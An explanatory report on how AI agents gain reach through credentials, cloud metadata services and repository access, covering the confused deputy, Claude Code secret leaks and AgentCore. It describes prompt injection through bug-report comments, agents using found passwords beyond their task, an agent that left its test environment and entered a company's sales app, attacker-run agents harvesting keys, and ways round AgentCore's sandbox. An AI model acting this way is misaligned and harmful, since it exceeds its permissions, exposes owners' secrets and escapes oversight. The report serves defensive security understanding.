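# How credentials, cloud metadata services and repository access widen what AI agents can reach

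## Credentials, permissions and an agent's reach

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a command shell, a code editor or a cloud provider's control interface. Developers use agents to repair code, run tests and manage servers. This work requires access to files and online services. An online service controls access by checking a credential, which is a piece of data, such as a password, key or token, that proves who is making a request.

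An AI agent usually works in an account, on a machine and through connections that somebody set up for a person or another program, where credentials for many other purposes are also accessible. An agent that can run commands can use any credential it can read, so it can often reach databases, code and cloud services that its task doesn't require. The main routes are long-lived keys on developers' machines, the metadata services that supply credentials to programs on cloud machines, and standing connections to code repositories. The problem is older than language models, and computer scientists developed much of the vocabulary for it in the 1970s and 1980s.

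### Where credentials enter an ordinary task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads the error message, edits a few lines of the source file, reruns the test and proposes the change to the team's code repository. This requires permission only to read and write one folder, run one test command and propose a change to one repository. Agents typically start with much more access than that.

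On ordinary operating systems, an agent started from a developer's shell, the program that accepts typed commands, runs under the developer's user account. It also receives a copy of the shell's settings, where developers often keep keys. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire in *Paradigm Regained*. The card game only needs to draw in its window, respond to the user and perhaps save a game, yet it runs with all of the user's authority and could search the user's email without breaking any rule of the system. An agent started from the shell has the same authority, but reading files and running commands are part of its normal work.

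Repository access involves another credential. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting service GitHub with an older type of access token. The token covers every repository the user can access, and the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It would need two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. GitHub offers narrower tokens, but the developer may next ask the agent to repair a failing build, which requires write access, and then to work on a different repository.

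If the tests run on a rented cloud machine, programs on it can request credentials issued to that machine from the cloud metadata service, an address that only the machine can reach. *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, part of Amazon's AWS documentation, describes such credentials as available to all applications that run on the machine. This means nobody has to store a long-term key there. But the agent is one of those applications, so it can still get credentials even if a developer has deleted every key from every file.

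Nothing in this setup is a break-in. Each credential is there because some person or program needed it.

### Credentials, permissions and roles

A credential is different from a permission, though people often use the words interchangeably. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. Parkinson and colleagues define a permission more exactly as one operation on one resource, and a credential as something that represents such permissions or lets somebody exercise them. The developer's GitHub token is a string of characters, and settings at GitHub determine what it allows, so nobody can tell its permissions by looking at it.

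A role is a cloud identity with a set of permissions that a program or person can take on temporarily. Roles come with temporary credentials, which AWS lets last from a few minutes to several hours. A long-lived credential stays valid for months, or until someone revokes it. AWS notes that temporary credentials otherwise work almost identically to long-term ones. Expiry therefore limits how long a misused credential is dangerous but not what its holder can do before it expires, and an agent can do a great deal in an hour.

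Many credentials are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for these tokens, defines the bearer as any party in possession of the token. The bearer can use the token without proving it holds a cryptographic key, so the standard calls for protecting tokens from disclosure in storage and in transit. A service that receives a valid token cannot tell from the token alone whether the developer, the developer's agent or a thief sent it.

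Exposure, theft and use of a credential are separate events. Exposure means that a person or program with no need for the credential can read it. Theft means that someone has copied it to a place its owner does not control. Use means that it has been presented to a service and accepted. A key can sit exposed in a settings file for a year without being stolen. An agent that reads the key and calls a database with it has used the key, even though no copy left the machine. A thief may hold a copy for months and never try it.

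The distinction matters because each event calls for a different response. Moving the key out of the file ends the exposure, but a copy that a thief already has keeps working until the owner revokes the key or it expires. Revocation does not undo what a caller has already done with the key, so the owner has to check the service's records to find that out. Those records cover only use of the key, so they cannot show that nobody copied it.

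### Ambient authority

The agent's command can open a file that has nothing to do with the test because file permissions depend on the account the command runs under. On Unix, the family of operating systems behind most servers, a program presents no credential when it asks to open a file. The system allows or refuses the request according to the account, regardless of the request's purpose or who prompted it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone who is judged worthy.

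Accounts are also a coarse unit for assigning permissions. Access lists name users, who seldom change, and in 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate party. An agent running under a developer's account therefore passes the same access checks as the developer.

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands to show that the access a program needs depends on how it receives its task. The ordinary copy command receives two file names as text and opens the files itself. Since the user might name any file, the command must be able to open every file the user can open. Another command does the same job with two files that the shell has already opened, so it needs access only to those two. An agent receives its task as text, like the copy command. An instruction such as "Fix the failing test" describes a job but doesn't grant permission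 to do it, so the permission has to come from the environment the agent runs in, which grants far more than the job requires.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority becomes dangerous when a program acts on requests from people who have less authority than it does. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard account, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also gathered statistics for the company, and the staff let it write files in its home directory so that it could save its statistics file. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging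 output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing in other directories would block users who have good reasons to send output there. Even a ban limited to its home directory could block somebody with legitimate access who wants a file there. Forbidding the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong only when the staff granted the extra permission, although nobody had changed it.

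The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the company, but could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user then passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user without access to the billing file cannot pass a capability for that file.

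A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. In the compiler's case, as Miller and colleagues put it, one party supplied the authorisation and another designated the resource. Similarly, an agent's developer supplies the authorisation, and a stranger's comment in a bug report can designate the file. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls language-model agents confused deputies "by construction", because they act on natural-language instructions that may be hostile, ambiguous or contaminated. That is slightly too strong, because an agent that holds no permission the stranger lacks can't be misused in this way, even if it follows the stranger's instructions.

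Separate keys for separate purposes would help only if the program tracks what each key is for. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every key it holds. An agent does this when it is refused access and tries the next credential it can find.

### Least privilege, reach and escalation

The classic answer to excess permission is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's survey. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a computer security course, reproduces the original page, where a footnote traces the wording to a 1974 text. The main reason given on that page is that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of interactions among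 privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. The argument does not depend on an attacker, so it applies directly to a well-meaning agent that makes a mistake.

Miller and Shapiro consider it unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and they find an enormous difference between the two. The distinction matters a great deal for an agent's reach. Permission covers what a program may do to things it can access directly, while authority also covers effects it can bring about through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

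For agents, the wider reading is the useful one. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as every operation it can cause, directly or through a credential or tool server it can get at. *Reach*, a plainer word for nearly the same thing, means everything an agent can get to, directly or through credentials it finds. An agent may have no permission on the production database, which serves real customers, but be able to read a file that contains the database password. The database is then within the agent's reach, even though a list of the agent's own permissions would not show it.

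Reach is hard to measure exactly because it depends on how other programs behave as well as on who holds which permission. Miller and Shapiro observe that a cautious calculation can still return a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The reliable "no" is useful in a security review.

Escalation means any growth in an agent's reach beyond what it was given for its task. This is broader than the common meaning in computer security, where the term often implies a software flaw that gives an intruder administrator rights. An agent can escalate without such a flaw by using a forgotten key or combining several permissions that look harmless individually.

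### What an agent adds, and four causes of escalation

All of this applies to ordinary scripts, which also run with the developer's authority. But a developer can read a script's steps before running it. If the database refuses a connection, the script stops with an error unless its author programmed a different response. An agent chooses its next step based on what it finds. After a refused connection, it may search the folder for database settings, find a password meant for another purpose and try it.

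Least privilege is usually applied by choosing a program's permissions in advance, which works poorly for AI agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a phone app's developer selects permissions for a fixed set of functions, and a reviewer can check the code against them. An agent has no fixed program to check, and the permissions it needs become known only with the task. The paper gives the example of a request to comment on one numbered issue in a code-hosting system. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else there. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it may already have read text from strangers.

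The designer also cannot simply forbid the agent to take direction from what it reads, because following such direction is sometimes part of doing the job well, as when an agent summarising an issue notices that it depends on another and covers both. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the difference between this and a harmful injected instruction depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents are poor at establishing that origin.

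Escalation can begin in four ways, and the failing test can illustrate each of them:

- An outsider places text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. This is prompt injection. A comment in a bug report asks for the contents of a settings file, and the agent posts them.
- The agent exceeds its task in pursuit of its own goal. Nobody misleads it. The test needs a database, the agent finds a password that opens one, and using the password gets the test to pass.
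- The agent makes a plain error. It confuses two names, or invents a step, and alters the production database in place of the test copy.
- An attacker runs the agent. Someone with a stolen credential or a foothold on a machine sets an agent to find out what else it opens. The agent does what its operator wants, and the starting point for measuring escalation is whatever the attacker held at the outset.

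The service may receive identical calls in all four cases. Even the agent's own records may not show whether it mistook a production password for a test password or knew the difference and used it anyway. The cause still matters because it determines which defences work. Filtering hostile instructions out of bug reports won't stop an agent that finds a password on its own. Training a model to refuse does little to stop an attacker who picks a different model.

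Reducing the agent's reach helps in more of these cases. Iyer and Babu point out that an injected instruction, a hallucinated plan or a single misstep can trigger a dangerous tool simply because it is available. In their example, an agent that has to summarise an email also has tools to send, forward and delete. When it reads a message from an attacker, the only protection is the model's refusal to misuse those tools. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this protection is weak because an attacker can search for the 1 per cent of cases missed by a check that correctly denies access 99 per cent of the time, and nobody can prove that a language model will enforce a rule every time.

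## Long-lived credentials on developer machines and in agent files

What an agent on a developer's machine can reach depends mainly on which credentials it can read there. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets (security companies' term for credentials stored as text), found an average of 150 per machine in a sample of developers' machines. Private keys made up 38 per cent of the distinct secrets, and credentials for cloud accounts, identity services and secret stores made up another 22 per cent. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers' machines. Do you?* (2026) warns against treating these figures as an estimate for every developer. They come from a trial of GitGuardian's own product, according to Express Computer's *Developer laptops are the credential store attackers are picking through in 2026*, and companies that join such a trial may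 not be typical.

### Where the credentials are stored

Developers keep many credentials in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. A project's database password is often stored in a settings file in the project folder and becomes an environment variable when the tests run. If the password is among the shell's environment variables, an agent launched from that shell can read it without opening any file.

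Command-line tools for cloud services save a login in the developer's home folder so the developer doesn't have to sign in for each command. SSH, the standard method of logging in to a remote machine, stores its private keys there too. File permissions normally stop the machine's other users from reading these files, but not an agent running under the developer's account. The shell also saves a history of commands, including any passwords typed as part of them.

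An attack in November 2026 showed which credentials code on a developer's machine can collect. Someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package, a toolkit for building agents, on the public index of Python packages. Their code ran whenever Python started. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), it collected environment variables whose names suggested secrets, the environments of up to 300 other running programs, project settings files, and saved logins for Azure, Docker, Git, Hugging Face and two package managers. Reading other programs' environments can expose a password that a developer gave to only one program and may assume the rest cannot see. A malicious version of the editor extension Nx Console targeted a similar set of data. The attackers didn't need an agent for this, only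 code running where the credentials were readable, and an agent running under the developer's account has that same access.

Credentials can also be stored in the settings files that connect agents to tool servers. A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The settings file lists the servers and has a slot for each credential, where a developer can paste in the credential itself or refer to one stored elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports that the security company Hush Security examined about 82,000 of these files on public GitHub and found a pasted credential in 12 per cent of the slots. Of the credentials whose access Hush could classify, 53 per cent opened a whole organisation, account, workspace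 or database. Of the credentials with a known expiry policy, 80 per cent did not expire by default.

Hush did not test any of the credentials, so some may no longer work. GitGuardian did test the 24,008 it found in a separate search of public MCP settings, and verified 2,117 (about 9 per cent) as valid.

### Why deleting a secret does not remove it

Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, stores each saved change, or commit, as a snapshot of the project. When a developer deletes a key and commits the deletion, the new snapshot omits the key, but earlier snapshots that included it still do. Anyone with a full copy of the repository can open them. A developer's local copy normally includes the whole history, so an agent working there can read the old versions as easily as the current files.

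Hush looked through up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 settings files that contained credentials. In 243 of them, someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in the history. Developers sometimes rewrite the history, replacing the old commits with cleaned ones, but a public archive of GitHub activity records even the commits they try to delete. Sharon Brizinov searched every such replacement since 2020 and found secrets that earned $25,000 in rewards for reporting them, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the security company Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65 per cent had leaked verified secrets, many of them in deleted copies of repositories and in developers' own repositories.

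The owner therefore has to revoke the key, but often doesn't. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64 per cent still worked, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*.

### How agents make new copies

Agents also put credentials into files that did not contain them before. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer before it runs most shell commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file inside the project folder. Some rules are patterns that cover, for example, any test command. Others record the exact command, including any database password in it, in plain text. This can happen even if the developer never typed the password, because an agent can read it in one file and write it into a command it proposes. In an account published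 by ironPeak, one developer describes approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, and later finding that the settings file had been committed to the repository with secrets in it.

Claude Code tries to keep this file out of Git. When it creates the file, it adds the name to a list of exclusions in the developer's personal Git settings. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* points out that this list stays on one laptop. A second developer who copies the project won't have the exclusion. The list also has no effect on a file that Git already tracks.

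Secrets also end up in files meant to help the agent remember. Developers write instruction files that tell an agent how a project works. Radware's *The New .env* describes one with a troubleshooting note that showed a placeholder next to the author's working key, so that the agent could tell them apart. Some agents save keys to their own memory files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, another security company, found secrets in transcripts of agent sessions, in memory files and in the handoff notes that agents write for the next session. In GitGuardian's trial, 40 per cent of the secrets on developers' machines were in the folders and logs of AI tools.

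An agent's transcript can be useful to an intruder even if it contains no passwords. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) presents a tool that searches agents' files for information about a user's intentions, current projects and connections to other systems. That information used to be spread across many applications, but an agent's transcript puts it in one place.

### Apiiro's count of public settings files

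Apiiro published the most detailed study of the "don't ask again" file on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November and collected 104,185 copies from 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (about 1.1 per cent) contained a total of 1,379 distinct secrets. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* lists 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys among them. Most of the files belonged to individuals, but 63 organisations also had files in the set, and one of their secrets was the owner's password for a medical-records app's cloud database.

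Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when it widened the search to include older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts. This total includes the smaller one, so adding the two would count the same secrets twice.

Apiiro judged each value it found by its format and context, as Menow's *Claude Code* explains, and did not log in with any of them. One of the organisations it contacted confirmed that its key had been live. The study is good evidence that credentials were exposed, but it does not show that anybody stole or used them, or how many still worked.

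A few days later, GitGuardian took a different measurement, counting all the distinct credentials that developers had pushed to GitHub in this file between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including those since removed. It found 31,088, of which 5,343 (about 17 per cent) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian could not explain the fall and referred the question to Anthropic.

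Files can also leave a machine without going through a code repository. A developer who publishes a project folder as a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, may publish the settings file with it. In April, the security company Lakera built a scanner to check npm packages for these files. It scanned about 46,500 packages and found 33 settings files with live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

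Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro's findings on Hacker News. He said that Claude Code had never removed secrets from what it saved, that many good tools existed for doing so, and that his team was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He recommended an automatic mode that eliminates manually maintained permission rules, but agreed when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in that mode. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

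The evidence weighs against Cherny's other argument, that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in because Claude Code excludes the file when it creates it. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found that every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit that changed the file listed Claude as co-author. A co-author line doesn't show who decided to include the file, but it makes a purely manual explanation hard to sustain. The gaps in the exclusion list explain the leaks even if Claude Code created the files.

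GitGuardian found that commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 leaked secrets at roughly twice the usual rate on public GitHub. It attributes this to developers using an agent to produce working prototypes faster than anyone decides where the credentials should go (Help Net Security, *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala of 4,022 proposed code changes from five coding agents. That study traced most of the live credentials leaked in such work to the humans involved, so the higher leak rate does not show that agents are simply more careless than people.

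### Why scanners missed them

Secret scanners catch only some of these mistakes. Apiiro ran two popular scanners on its 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. These tools look mainly for known formats, such as the prefix that a provider puts on its keys, or for long random strings, so they can miss a password in a database command, which may be an ordinary word. Hush found the same problem in tool-server settings, where 55 per cent of the pasted credentials had no format that a scanner could link to a vendor.

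Nearly all these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Apiiro sells protection for coding agents, so it benefits from a study in which free scanners fail. GitGuardian's *AI Agent Security* advertises a product for the same market. Hush, Lakera, Radware, Wiz and SpecterOps are also security businesses, and GitLab's guide recommends features of its own paid plans. Cherny did not dispute that Claude Code saves the commands, so the mechanism is not in doubt. The counts are less certain, especially where nobody tested the credentials.

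### How quickly an agent finds a leaked credential

GitGuardian also tested how well AI agents find secrets. It used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and several agents plan and carry out the steps. GitGuardian removed any dedicated secrets scanner and pointed the agents at a simulated GitHub repository with nine credentials planted across settings files, the commit history and side branches. Some prompts asked for exposed secrets, while others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security.

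In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. It also recovered an AWS key that had been added in one commit and deleted in the next. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test covers only discovery.

A Help Net Security article written from GitGuardian's perspective treats the unprompted search as the agent's own decision. That is true, but it is less surprising than it sounds because ARTEX is built for security assessments, which normally include looking for secrets. The result shows that an agent can find keys with ordinary file and version-history tools if it looks for them, but not that an agent asked to fix a failing test would look.

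In a case that Microsoft reported on 5 November 2026, an attacker's agent searched public GitHub and found a client secret, a password that an application uses to identify itself. The agent used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service where companies store other keys and passwords. The attack worked because somebody had published the secret, the secret was still valid, and the application had permission to read the vault. Revoking the secret or narrowing the application's permissions would have stopped it.

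Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. How the agent responded to an error may matter more than its speed. Its first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. Microsoft treats such sequences as indications of how the agents behave. This caution is sensible because an outside observer sees only the requests.

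Accounts differ on whether this agent ran on ARTEX. Help Net Security places the case in an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it to agent software in general. The wider use of ARTEX is well documented. Its author published it in July 2026, and by August attackers were using it to search GitHub for secrets and enter Azure and Microsoft 365 accounts with them, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that by November Microsoft had seen six groups adopt it, some of them state-sponsored. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in the tool, which sends rapid bursts of varied requests that stand out in a service's records.

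A default password meant for local development can widen the reach of any agent that guesses it. In one ARTEX breach, a researcher was running security benchmarks when the agent left its isolated test environment and got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a developer tools company. The application was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' local work. No attacker was involved, and WorkOS called the interaction unintended. The researcher deleted the customer data that the agent had obtained.

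### Harvesting credentials in bulk

Amazon reported that for about a month from 3 October 2026, attackers' agents running on ARTEX searched the internet for badly protected AI applications and stole the keys that those applications used to pay for language models. The agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the model requests used in the next searches. In one campaign, the operators told the agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach, an inventory that defenders ought to make of their own credentials before an attacker does.

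Amazon learned this from records of the campaign in the agents' memory, which the agents included in requests to decoy systems that Amazon had set up to look like model services. The records named hundreds of targets, but Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's warning that the named targets were not necessarily breached.

In September, Google reported two more, separate cases. In one, an attacker with access to a company's cloud systems used a coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a credential-harvesting campaign in under six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. In the other, Google found an attacker's server that managed more than 23,800 harvested secrets. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* adds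 that attackers have begun to search the settings files of AI development tools. Keys for AI models are themselves worth money, and the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell cloud services and security products. Outsiders cannot check the records behind their counts of thefts, so readers largely have to trust the companies.

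### A credential that only the agent can read

Suppose the password for a test database is in a file that only the agent can open. The password is exposed whenever the agent doesn't need it for its current task. The agent needs it while repairing a database test. If the developer then asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake, the password becomes exposed, even though nobody has changed the file.

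The answer for the first task changes if "need" is read more strictly. Repairing the test requires a database connection, but another program could make that connection without showing the agent the password. The agent then never needs to read the password, and by the same reasoning every credential an agent can read counts as exposed.

The stricter reading is safer for agents, even though exposure is very common under it. The same argument applies to an ordinary database program, which could also do without seeing its password, but a reviewer can check in the program's code where the password goes. An agent may put the password into a proposed command, a transcript or a memory file, and a stranger whose text the agent reads may be able to get it posted in public. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, that stranger has authority to read the file without having permission.

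It is also hard to be sure which parts of an agent can read a credential. Microsoft studied Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's agent in automated jobs on GitHub. The software could remove credentials from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but the agent's separate file-reading tool did not have the same restrictions. The agent could use that tool to read the job's Anthropic key and potentially other credentials. A check of the shell alone would have missed this path, which Anthropic has since blocked.

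## Cloud metadata services and the identity of the machine

Credentials are on a developer's machine because somebody saved them there. On a rented cloud machine, nobody needs to save any, because programs can request them from the cloud metadata service. An agent running on that machine can use the service as easily as the program it was meant for.

### How a program gets the machine's credentials

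Suppose a web application on a cloud machine needs to read pictures from the company's cloud storage. Without a metadata service, someone has to put a long-lived key on that machine and on every machine the company adds when traffic grows. Copies of the key end up in setup scripts and backups, and whoever replaces the key has to find them all.

With a metadata service, an administrator creates a role that can read the pictures and assigns it to the machine. The provider issues temporary credentials for that role and makes them available through the metadata service. When the application calls the storage service, the provider's programming library checks the usual files and settings for credentials. If it finds none, it gets them from the metadata service and replaces them before they expire, so the developer never handles a key.

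The metadata service supplies an application's first cloud credential, so it can't require one from the application. A request from the machine is enough. Amazon's service normally gives every program on the machine the same credentials, whereas a password file has an owner and permissions that can limit who reads it.

The main benefit of temporary credentials is that someone who copies them to another machine loses access when they expire. This benefit is weaker against code that stays on the machine, because it can request new credentials for as long as it runs.

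An agent can also use the machine's role without looking for it. If a failing test needs a file from cloud storage, the agent may run the provider's command-line tool, which fetches the role's credentials automatically. The agent then gets the file but may never learn whose permissions it used.

### The Capital One breach and Amazon's second version

In 2019 an intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One, a US bank that kept the data in Amazon's cloud storage. The bank ran a web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website, on a cloud machine. A configuration error let the intruder make the firewall send requests for her, and she used this to get the credentials for the machine's role from the metadata service. Those credentials gave her access to the customer files because the role could list and read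 the bank's storage.

Security specialists call this server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to make a request that an outsider can't make directly. The firewall was a confused deputy. It had authority because of its location on the machine, and the intruder used that authority. No AI agent took part. A correct configuration would have stopped the breach, and so would a role without access to customer files, which a firewall has little reason to read.

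At the time, Amazon's metadata service answered any plain request to read an address. In November 2019 Amazon added a second version, which requires the caller to first ask for a session token, using a type of request that programs normally use to send data. The caller must then include the token in a header, an extra line of information sent with each later request. The token is separate from the cloud credentials and works only with the metadata service. An outsider who tricks a server into fetching something can usually choose the address but not the type of request or its headers, so they can't get a token or send one. Amazon's service also refuses to issue a token if the request carries the header that proxies add when they forward someone else's traffic.

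The second version also limits network hops, the steps from one network device to the next. By default, the reply carrying the session token can travel only one hop, which normally keeps it on the machine.

Google and Microsoft use a simpler check. Their metadata services require a fixed header on every request and reject requests that appear to have been forwarded, but neither requires a session token. Both services supply tokens for identities that programs use, which Google calls service accounts and Microsoft calls managed identities.

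The second version of Amazon's metadata service protects a machine only if the first is switched off. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that Amazon does not disable the first version by default on its ordinary cloud machines.

### When an agent can run code

These protections work because an outsider who induces a request controls only part of it. An agent with a shell controls the whole request, so it can ask for a session token and set the right headers just as the provider's own library does. Unit 42 likewise says that in environments built to run code, the version of the metadata service doesn't affect whether the code can get the credentials.

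The protections still matter for an agent that can only fetch web pages. Such an agent is in much the same position as Capital One's firewall. A stranger's text may lead it to fetch the metadata service's address, but the request fails if the agent's tool can't set headers or change the type of request. Giving the same agent a shell removes that protection, even if the machine and its role stay the same.

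Browsers normally block web pages from sending the request that the second version of Amazon's metadata service requires. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes a test in which a program controlling a cloud browser from outside altered the browser's requests after they had left the page, and the metadata service accepted them. The attacker in this test already had permission to control the browser, which a stranger whose text appears on a page does not have.

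### Containers that borrow the machine's role

One machine often runs many workloads, which are programs or services with separate jobs. They commonly run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs but share the machine's operating system. Kubernetes, the most widely used software for managing containers, distributes them across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine needs a role for its own tasks, such as downloading container images (the packages from which containers start) and connecting to the network.

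A container without its own cloud identity can use the machine's role. Its requests leave through the machine's network, so the metadata service treats them as coming from the machine. An agent that runs tests in a container may therefore be able to download every team's images, though nobody decided to give it that permission.

Workload identity gives each workload its own role. The cluster gives the container a signed token that names the workload, and the cloud provider exchanges the token for temporary credentials for that role. In Google's Kubernetes service, a substitute metadata service on each machine intercepts the container's request and returns the workload's credentials instead of the machine's.

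In Amazon's Kubernetes service, a container with its own role may still be able to reach the machine's metadata service, so administrators have to block that access separately. The one-hop limit blocks a container that has its own virtual network, because that network adds a second hop. Administrators sometimes raise the limit to two so that containers can use the metadata service, which removes the protection. A container that shares the machine's network can reach the service under either limit.

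### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, supplies credentials in the same way. Each session runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own metadata service, and the customer can assign it a role. Runtime runs the agent's program, Harness is a ready-made agent built on Runtime, Code Interpreter runs code that agents write, and Browser lets agents use web pages. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials", and adds that the customer's choice of network restrictions doesn't change how the credentials are delivered.

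A customer can give a code interpreter its own role. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains that anyone in the same AWS account with permission to open a session and submit code can then do whatever that role allows, even if their own permissions are much narrower. An administrator who lets a colleague run code there may not realise that the colleague could then read, for example, the company's customer records.

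In September 2025 Sonrai Security reported that the interpreter's sandbox mode did not protect the role's credentials, although it blocks connections to the internet and to most AWS services. According to Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, submitted code could read the credentials and return them to the caller as output. The caller could then use them outside the sandbox, where more of the role's permissions worked. AWS had a filter that rejected code mentioning the metadata service, but the researchers got past it easily. AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the interpreter's role. It published its page on credentials in response to the report.

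Unit 42 found that data could also leave the sandbox without passing through the caller. The sandbox still allowed code to look up domain names, and code could hide data in those names. AWS had described the sandbox mode as completely isolated but has since corrected the description. It recommends a private network mode with a filter on domain lookups for customers who need full isolation.

Runtime had a different weakness. Its metadata service accepted requests without a session token, so a request-forgery flaw in the customer's program could have exposed the role's credentials. The second version of the service, which requires a token, does help here because Runtime is meant to run the customer's own program, not code submitted by strangers. On 14 February 2026, AWS made this version the only one available to newly deployed agents. Since 30 June, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore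 Runtime*, Runtime has rejected calls to any agent whose settings don't require it.

That change does not stop a caller who has permission to run commands in the microVM. BeyondTrust, another security company, found that one permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, was enough to read the credentials of a Runtime or Harness role. The commands run with administrator rights alongside the agent, and the model never sees them, so its training and guardrails can't stop them. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission. Agents that require an outside login token instead of an AWS identity reject calls that rely on it. BeyondTrust reports no reply from AWS to this finding, but cites AWS's advice to withhold the permission from anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly.

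Runtime and Harness still require a role. Code Interpreter and Browser work without one, and a microVM without a role has no credentials to expose. Many calculations don't require calls to AWS, so an agent can do them without a role.

Detecting misuse takes extra setup. By default, AWS's audit log doesn't record calls to run commands or submit code. A separate log records the text of commands sent to Runtime and Harness, but customers have to set up an equivalent for Code Interpreter. For Browser, AWS offers only usage records, which don't show what happened inside the session. Sonrai adds that calls made with stolen credentials appear under the interpreter's identity, so they can look like its normal work.

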